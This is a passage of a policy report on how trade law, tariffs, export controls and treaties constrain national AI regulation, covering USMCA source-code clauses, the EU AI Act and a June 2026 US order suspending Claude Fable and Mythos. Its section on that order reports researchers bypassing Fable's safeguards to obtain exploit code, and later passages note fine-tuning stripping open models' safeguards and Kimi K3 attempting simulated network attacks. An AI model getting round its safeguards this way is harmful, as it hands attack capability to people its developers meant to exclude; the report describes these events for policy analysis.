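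Canada could improve its chances by changing the law so that developers report any model above a certain size and the institute then decides, giving written reasons, whether to examine the model's code. The institute would have to do any examination itself, because the exception gives access to regulators and courts and does not mention private auditors.

If that failed, Canada could argue under the general exceptions that the audit was necessary to protect life or health. The United States would propose less intrusive tests, and Canada would have to show why they were inadequate. Irion thinks a law limited to high-risk AI would fit these exceptions better than a broad one.

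The security exception is more promising. USMCA lets each country apply measures that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and it doesn't limit them to a short list of situations as the WTO does. The exception would probably protect a Canadian law that required audits of whether models could help people build biological weapons. It would be much harder to invoke for an audit that looked for bias in hiring. Canada could therefore probably defend a carefully written audit requirement aimed at catastrophic risks, though it might still face American tariffs.

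### What trade officials did to the EU AI Act

The best evidence that source-code clauses influence AI laws comes from inside the European Commission. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, a report for the news site Euractiv (Bertuzzi, 2023), describes internal documents that Kristina Irion, who wrote *Algorithms Off-limits?*, obtained through a freedom of information request. In them, the trade department made several requests to the digital policy department about the draft AI Act. A digital trade agreement had led officials to restrict access to source code for public authorities and outside auditors.

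Under the final law, authorities must meet two conditions before they see the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as one that selects job applicants, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. Access must be necessary to check whether the system complies, and the authorities must first have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. The Commission's 2021 proposal had only the first condition. Concern for companies' secrets could have led to the second without any trade agreement. The documents are therefore good evidence of influence, but they do not show that the text would otherwise have stayed the same.

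The public learned of these discussions slowly. In April 2023, another campaigner asked for the trade department's documents on the AI Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, the Commission withheld some of them, partly to protect its position in trade talks. It released more in September 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act, which was too late for opponents of the trade department's advice to change the law.

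The EU has, however, given itself strong powers over the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials who evaluate a general-purpose model may demand its source code and weights, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also tell the developer to switch off logs that would record their actions. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

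The European Commission must issue a decision for each model, which fits the usual exceptions to source-code clauses better than a demand that applies to everyone. The EU also has no trade agreement with the United States that contains such a clause, so the American government could not use one to defend American developers. Canada, Mexico and Japan have less freedom because they have accepted these clauses in agreements with the United States.

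### Tariff threats

The United States can pressure foreign regulators without a treaty. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose practices the US government finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory".

On 23 July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms. The Commission's reasons were that Google had favoured its own shopping and hotel services in search results and had restricted app developers from directing users to cheaper offers outside its app store (Feng 2026, *Trump threatens the EU with huge retaliatory tariffs*, Yicai). American lawmakers had already called for a Section 301 investigation of the EU's digital laws (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The day after the fine, Donald Trump announced one,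 predicting "a substantial TARIFF" and saying the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

Trump has made similar threats over digital services taxes. In June he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new ones, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

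The United States opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil in 2025, partly over digital trade and electronic payments. Brazil's government still sent a bill to regulate large platforms to the Brazilian Congress that September, and had not withdrawn it when CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* appeared in 2026. CSIS reports that South Korea also came under pressure over a narrower proposal on how platforms treat merchants. It concludes that small economies accept American demands in return for lower tariffs, while large ones with strong domestic support for regulation mostly resist.

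Canada is a partial exception to this pattern. In 2024, the United States began a complaint under USMCA about Canada's digital services tax. No panel had ruled by June 2025, when Trump broke off trade talks and threatened tariffs. The threat led Canada to cancel the tax within days.

American officials say the foreign laws discriminate. The EU had applied the Digital Markets Act to seven companies by 2024. Five were American, one was China's ByteDance, and one was Booking, which is based in the Netherlands but has an American parent. Critics suspect that the EU chose its size thresholds to catch American companies and spare European ones. The EU answers that every company above the thresholds faces the same duties, and that only very large platforms have enough power over customers and competitors to do what the law forbids.

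The American complaint deserves an answer, because the meat-label case showed that a law can discriminate without mentioning nationality. But counting the companies' nationalities can't settle whether the law discriminates, since a law against monopolies affects companies from the countries that have them. The test should be whether the EU excuses a European company that has comparable power and does the same things.

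This argument matters even more for AI. Nearly all the companies that make frontier models are American or Chinese, so almost any law regulating them elsewhere will mainly affect foreign companies. If an unequal effect were enough to prove discrimination, most countries could not regulate these models.

Trade rules can also protect a government from this pressure. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled against tariffs that the United States had imposed on China under Section 301. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer had enough judges to hear the case, so the ruling never took effect. A government that wants to regulate American technology companies would be safer if the WTO could still enforce its rules.

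### Evidence that would settle the matter

People on both sides often cite a proven case to support a claim that nobody has tested.

| Claim | Standing | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Trade rulings can make governments repeal laws | Proven | How often it happens, compared with how often governments keep a law after losing |
| Tariff threats can do the same | Proven for Canada's tax | Whether the EU and Brazil weaken their laws |
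| Trade commitments weaken laws before anyone complains | Plausible, with some documents | Drafts and legal advice from before and after trade officials intervene |
| Source-code clauses forbid audits of frontier models before release | Mere assertion so far | A panel ruling or an agreed interpretation |
| Digital market laws single out American companies | Disputed | How regulators treat European companies that do the same things |

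Researchers could also compare countries that have accepted source-code clauses with similar countries that haven't. The case for regulatory chill would be much stronger if the countries with the clauses passed fewer laws requiring audits and their officials cited the clauses when rejecting proposals. A difference in the number of laws alone would be weak evidence, because governments that dislike regulation may be more willing to accept the clauses.

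Without waiting for this research, the United States, Mexico and Canada could jointly declare that a "specific" inspection includes a safety check on a named model before its release, and that model weights are not source code. Companies would still be protected against forced technology transfer. If the US government refused, Mexico and Canada would at least know that it wanted the clause to restrict safety checks too.

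## Can one country regulate a global technology alone?

A law can comply with every trade commitment and still fail because the companies it covers move abroad. Some people expect a race to the bottom, in which countries loosen their rules to attract or keep firms. Others expect the Brussels effect, in which firms apply the rules of a large, strict market everywhere because following one standard is cheaper than following several.

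### Delaware and California

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named the two outcomes after American states. An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and more than two-thirds of the largest companies have chosen Delaware. Critics say Delaware attracted them by favouring managers over shareholders, though economists still disagree about whether its law is worse than other states'.

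California had the opposite influence. Congress let it set stricter limits on car exhaust than other states, and its market was too large for carmakers to give up. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's. This "California effect" also reached Europe. German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, so in the 1980s they supported strict European limits, which were harder for their French and Italian rivals to meet.

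The two cases differ in what the law regulates. A car sold in Los Angeles has to meet California's limits even if it was built in Stuttgart, but a company can escape a state's company law by incorporating somewhere else. Rules on products should therefore remain more effective in an open economy than rules on where or how a firm works.

### Evidence from pollution

Economists have looked for a race to the bottom mostly in pollution rules, whose costs they can measure. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor compared 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports from Canada and Mexico grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the 20 industries hit hardest, the increase in net imports that Levinson and Taylor attributed to regulation equalled more than half of the total growth in trade.

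Rema Hanna followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010). The Clean Air Act put tougher rules on factories in counties with dirty air, so some firms faced much more regulation than others. The Act led the regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. They did not especially favour developing countries, which suggests they were not looking for the weakest rules.

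Strict US rules still achieved most of what Congress wanted. In *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018), Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that factories' emissions of the main air pollutants fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, even though output grew. They attributed most of the fall to regulation and little of it to trade.

AI developers might respond in the same way to a moderate rule. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model is unlikely to move abroad to save $20 million on safety tests, but it would have a strong reason to move if its government banned the training. Relocation also matters more when the danger is catastrophic. When a dirty factory moves to Mexico, Americans breathe cleaner air, but they would gain little safety if a reckless AI project moved there, because it could still harm them.

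### The five conditions for the Brussels effect

*The Brussels Effect* (2020), by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, explains why firms outside Europe often follow EU rules. Bradford argues that five conditions must hold for this to happen. AI models meet some of them better than others.

| Condition | Do AI models meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Market size:** firms cannot afford to leave | Mostly; the EU has about 450 million fairly rich people |
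| **Regulatory capacity:** officials can detect and punish breaches | Partly; the EU has strong legal powers but few experts |
| **Strict standards:** politicians want tougher rules than other countries have | Yes when the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, less clearly since |
| **Inelastic targets:** the regulated activity cannot move away | Yes for sales to Europeans, no for training |
| **Non-divisibility:** making different versions costs too much | Often for training, rarely for filters and features |

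The last condition explains why some EU rules spread and others don't. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in profit in Europe. Following a European rule on training data would cost it $200 million a year if it applied the rule to its only model, and $600 million if it trained a second model for Europeans, so it would follow the rule worldwide. But if checking users' ages would cost $100 million worldwide and only $20 million in Europe, it would check only Europeans. If a rule cost more than $1 billion either way, the developer would leave Europe.

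In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later. It added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Around the same time, it gave users everywhere a setting to turn off their chat history.

### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU AI Act covers companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish training-data summaries, which people outside Europe can also read.

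In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a code of practice that the European Commission offered as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models promise to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Several of these companies had already published safety policies, so the Act has probably done more to make existing practices mandatory than to change them.

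Companies have also withheld products from Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not give the EU its next Llama models that handled images as well as text, and its licences for some later ones excluded European companies. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until the spring of 2025. These decisions are weak evidence about the AI Act. Meta blamed uncertainty over privacy law, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, and both announcements came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began.

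The EU then postponed a large part of the law. Duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and delayed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

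One practical explanation is that companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, and those standards were late. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that businesses were worried about the lack of standards and guidance. The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have made the duties start once standards and other support were ready, or on the two new dates at the latest.

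Another explanation is competition. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment was meant to reduce the regulatory burden as well as deal with implementation problems. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause so that Europe would not fall behind. Critics also blame pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration, which has threatened tariffs over other EU digital laws.

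The missing standards alone would justify a delay, but the EU could instead have finished them faster or started with simpler rules. Competition probably made a long delay more attractive. The result shows less sign of American pressure, because the EU did not postpone the rules that matter most to American developers. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

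The EU also kept its requirement that AI-generated text, images, sound and video be marked in a way software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says the requirement applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December. The amendment is therefore only modest evidence for a race to the bottom. A second postponement in 2027, after the standards were ready, would be much stronger evidence.

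### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could cut off worldwide access to an AI model within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on computer security.

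Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

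Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bradford's theory describes companies that choose to apply one market's rule everywhere because separate versions cost too much, whereas Anthropic had no separate version to offer.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the known vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

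Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it later gave evidence that others could check. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the order kept little from attackers. The government could still have worried that the same method would lead to something worse.

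#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company that it needs an export licence, without consulting the public first. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

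Lawyers raised several objections:

- **Use is not export.** A user sends a question to a computer in a data centre and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export.
- **Congress had not clearly given this power.** In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.
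- **The order was too broad.** The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere, including allies.
- **The software may have been public.** Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations exempt widely distributed software.

The government's best reply is that access to Fable would slowly export the technology if Chinese developers could copy many of its abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, in this case to millions of questions. But the essay in the Harvard Law Review blog points out that people can also work out source code from finished software, and the regulations do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein also suggests that particular answers could count as controlled technology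 if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak reason to ban all foreign use unless the filters don't work.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

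#### How the controls ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees back. It withdrew the controls on both models four days later, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

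According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the conservative think tank AEI, quotes Lutnick and says his department "strong-armed" the company. Anthropic had already worked with officials on testing before release, so the letter did not start that cooperation, but it probably made refusal harder. Like the German carmakers, Anthropic then asked for strong rules that would apply equally to its competitors.

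The United States needed no treaty to do any of this because it had jurisdiction over the developer, which controlled the servers that held the weights. The EU could have fined Anthropic or banned Fable in Europe, but it could not have made the company withdraw the model from Americans.

#### What the order cost

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. The next day a Chinese developer, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this and similar releases from Rio de Janeiro and Japan as responses to the ban. But developers could not have trained competitive models overnight, so the ban may explain how they marketed the models but probably not why they built them.

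Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the ban also hurt the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis denies that the ban was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and thinks it may have reflected a real security concern. He may well be right about the motive, but a European hospital that lost access would have had the same problem either way.

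Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Using unilateral power over a technology encourages even allies to seek alternatives, although few countries could afford to build a frontier AI model.

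### Chips and rented computers

The United States has more power abroad over AI chips than over AI models, because foreign developers depend on chips that American companies design. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers responded partly by renting computers with these chips in other countries and using them online.

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule in November 2026 to close this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

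Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Owners cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several connected sites. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns and later turns over to Chinese customers. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence.

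The United States also added licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. When AI work moves abroad, a country that controls an essential input can still restrict it. Britain could not do the same, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia does not need Britain's permission to buy Nvidia chips.

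The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's export classification for model weights, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in 2025. A company checking whether its next model needs a licence therefore has less written law to consult than it would have had under Biden's rule.

US chip controls seem to hurt Chinese AI developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser object that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed despite three years of controls. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so this does not show that they failed.

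Chinese developers have several ways around American export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts how American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could also weaken the controls, because developers who learn from American models this way need less computing power, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* describes a Chinese model, reportedly trained on Chinese chips, that may match Mythos in cybersecurity.

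Chip controls can delay each new model, perhaps by months. But they are a poor way to enforce safety rules, because they restrict sales based on who the customer is and do not make models safer.

### Models that nobody can recall

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The Chinese government could order the company to take them down, but people who had already downloaded them would still have copies. A government can forbid hospitals and companies on its territory to use a model, though it would struggle to find everyone who kept a copy at home. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* overstates this difficulty when it says that no country can suddenly ban the use of such models, which it considers one of their attractions.

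British and American government testers examined the earlier Kimi K3 in July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested without their usual safeguards, succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test based on 41 vulnerabilities in one piece of software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying these attacks.

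Even good safeguards may not last once a model is public. Gomes cites research by Britain's AI Security Institute which found that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes. In June Anthropic could add a new filter to Fable and make every user go through it, whereas Moonshot cannot make Kimi's users switch to a safer version if it publishes one.

US export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s for a similar reason. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon, but programmers shared the methods in publications and free software, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Frontier models are harder to create than encryption programs, so a government can still act before release if the developer is on its territory.

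Governments also have some control over very large models after release. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips even at half a byte each, so most people will use such a model through a company that hosts it. A government can require hosts on its territory to filter requests or report attacks. Smaller models are much harder to police because they run on ordinary computers. Gomes adds that some of them escape the EU AI Act's strictest duties, since the Act presumes that a model is especially risky only if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

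### What a country can do alone

A country with a large market can regulate what companies sell to its people without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It can require tests before release, labels on AI-generated material and compensation for victims, and most developers will comply because they want the customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already requires security assessments before developers offer AI services to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. China's example shows that a country can review models before release and still have a competitive industry. It does not show that China guards well against catastrophes, because the reviews cover political content as well as safety.

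If a large market is also home to the developers, its government can stop a training run or a release. The United States and China can do this, but the EU can do it only for the few leading developers based in Europe. The United States can also delay foreign developers by withholding chips.

A small country such as Kenya can regulate how people use AI on its territory, but it has much less power over how companies design AI models. If a developer earned $5 million a year in Kenya, it would leave rather than spend $20 million on tests that only Kenya required. Kenya could avoid this by requiring the developer to pass the EU's tests instead, which would cost the company little extra if it already sold the model in Europe. Kenya would get some of the benefit of a large market's rules, though it would have no vote on them.

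No country, however large its market, can stop every foreign developer from training a dangerous model or recover weights that people have downloaded. If its own defences would not be enough, it needs other governments to stop the danger before it leaves their territory.

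## Do treaties restrain dangerous technologies?

A country that cannot stop a dangerous project abroad has to rely on other governments to keep their promises. The broadest study of whether they do, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., PNAS, 2022), is discouraging.

### What 224 studies found

Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. His co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

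Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with an increase in child labour.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed to help. Enforcement here means penalties such as fines or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. This is a problem for supporters of an AI inspectorate, because inspection without a penalty is only oversight. Before seeing the results, the team had announced in a published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social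 determinants*, that it would compare treaties by subject and by enforcement.

But the method has a serious weakness. To combine studies of very different things, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A treaty that cut pollution by 1%, with an uncertainty of 0.25%, would score 4, while one that cut it by 20%, with an uncertainty of 20%, would score only 1. The scores therefore show how confident researchers can be that a treaty had an effect, but are much less informative about the size of that effect.

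Researchers also struggle to establish what would have happened without a treaty. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic approval. If so, a bad record afterwards may partly reflect which governments signed. When almost every country joins a treaty, researchers have few non-members to compare with members. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is probably the most admired environmental treaty, yet Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found a shortage of rigorous studies that isolate its effects.

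Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. That is a sensible starting assumption for AI, but their conclusion rests on an average over dozens of treaties, many of them about how governments treat their own people. Such an average is a poor guide to a treaty that puts inspectors in data centres. A few treaties on dangerous products are a closer comparison.

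### Four treaties on dangerous products

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it bans** | Making and using ozone-depleting chemicals, in stages | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons | Making and keeping biological weapons | Nuclear weapons for all but five members |
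| **How others detect cheating** | National reports, measurements of the air | Inspections of weapons sites and chemical plants | No inspectorate | Inspections of nuclear material |
| **Cost of staying out** | No trade with members in the chemicals | No trade with members in some chemicals | Almost none | Little access to foreign nuclear technology |
| **Who pays** | Rich members help poorer ones | Owners pay to destroy their weapons | Members fund a tiny office | Members fund inspections, rich ones most |

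The Montreal Protocol has the best results. Its members have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it bans, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C*. The WMO expects the ozone layer to recover by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Cheating has been hard to hide because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. Scientists detected new emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the scientists published their findings.

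Some of this progress would have come without a treaty. The United States banned most aerosols containing these chemicals in 1978, and DuPont, the largest American producer, said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready within five years, given the right incentives. The "World Avoided" model, which simulates a world without the Montreal Protocol, overstates the treaty's benefit because, as Eos explains, it assumes that nobody would ever have noticed the damage. The real benefit is probably still large, because negotiators first agreed only to halve use of the main chemicals by 1998 and then brought a full phase-out in rich countries forward to the end of 1995.

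Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of them had been destroyed. Four countries are not members. The convention has been less successful against governments willing to lie. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining. The other members suspended Syria's vote in response. No member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

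The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members and a support office of about four people. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and only in 1992 did President Boris Yeltsin admit that the military was responsible. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the trade secrets of honest companies.

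President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They missed it because they checked only the material Iraq had declared. Most members have since accepted rules that let inspectors visit undeclared places. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes largely under American pressure.

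Four cases cannot prove what makes a treaty work, especially when the problems differ so much. A government can hide a fermenter far more easily than a uranium plant, which may explain why the biological convention has no inspectors and why the Soviet Union could cheat on it for so long. Still, of the four treaties, the biological convention was the least likely to catch a cheat and penalized countries least for staying out, and it also had the largest known violation.

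### How trade limits make countries want to join

Suppose 101 equal countries consider banning a harmful chemical. Joining the ban would cost each country $4 billion a year more than it gained from its own restraint. Each would benefit from the others' restraint whether it joined or not, so none would join.

Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders in the chemical and in products that contain it. A country loses $0.1 billion a year for each partner it can no longer trade with in these goods. If 70 of the other 100 countries have joined, a country that joins loses $4 billion from the ban and $3 billion in trade with the 30 outsiders. If it stays out, it loses $7 billion in trade with the 70 members.

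| Others that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| 70 | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| 90 | $5 billion | $9 billion |

Once the treaty has more than 70 members, every remaining country does better by joining. With fewer than 70, members would do better to leave, and the treaty would collapse. If a fund paid each member $3 billion a year, countries would benefit from joining once 55 others had joined.

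The Montreal Protocol's negotiators used both trade limits and aid. Few developing countries apart from Mexico joined until 1990, when rich members agreed to create a fund for poorer ones. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) puts the initial sum at $160 million for three years, with another $80 million for when India and China joined. South Korea's costs looked much higher than the aid it could expect, and it could probably have made enough of the restricted chemicals for itself. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, largely to markets it risked losing under the trade limits, and it joined in 1992. The OECD cautions that nobody can separate the effect of the trade limits from that of the aid.

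The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with countries that don't join. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) describes similar limits on trade with non-members in the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste.

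A threat works only if members are willing to carry it out. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the Montreal Protocol's threat of a trade ban was believable because the ban also protected members' industries from firms that moved production to countries outside the treaty. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. But it had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could negotiate an easier target first. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target. Barrett adds that tougher penalties can backfire because governments that fear them may insist on weaker promises.

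Penalties may not fully explain why treaties work, either. Lundberg and colleagues studied promises in trade agreements to control ozone-depleting chemicals. The promises held down consumption of many of these chemicals, and they seemed to work about as well when the agreement provided no way to enforce them.

For AI, advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold from countries that stay out of a treaty, because hardly any country can make them. If the United States, China and the main chip-making countries all joined, staying out would hurt a country from the first day, even if the treaty had fewer than 70 members. The threat to withhold chips would be much less believable if the United States or China stayed out, because the members would have to cut off one of their largest trading partners.

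Robert Trager and colleagues proposed limits on goods made with AI, but these would be less practical. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them. They dropped it in 1993, after experts told them that such chemicals often left no trace in a finished circuit board. A car designed with an unlicensed AI model would also show no trace of it.

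### Would WTO law allow it?

If members of an AI treaty refused to sell chips to a WTO member that stayed out, that country could challenge the refusal. It would break the general rule against export bans and the most-favoured-nation rule, so the treaty's members would have to defend it under the general exceptions or the security exception.

The shrimp case is somewhat encouraging, because the United States kept its ban once it accepted other methods that worked equally well. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban was similarly flexible, because it exempted non-members that proved they were keeping to the same limits. An AI treaty could likewise let any country buy chips if it accepted inspections, whether or not it had signed. That would be much easier to defend than punishing countries for refusing to sign.

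No WTO member has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. This is only mildly reassuring, since nearly every country that might have complained had joined the treaty. Supporters of AI limits would also have to show that the limits were necessary, with much weaker evidence of harm than scientists had of damage to the ozone layer.

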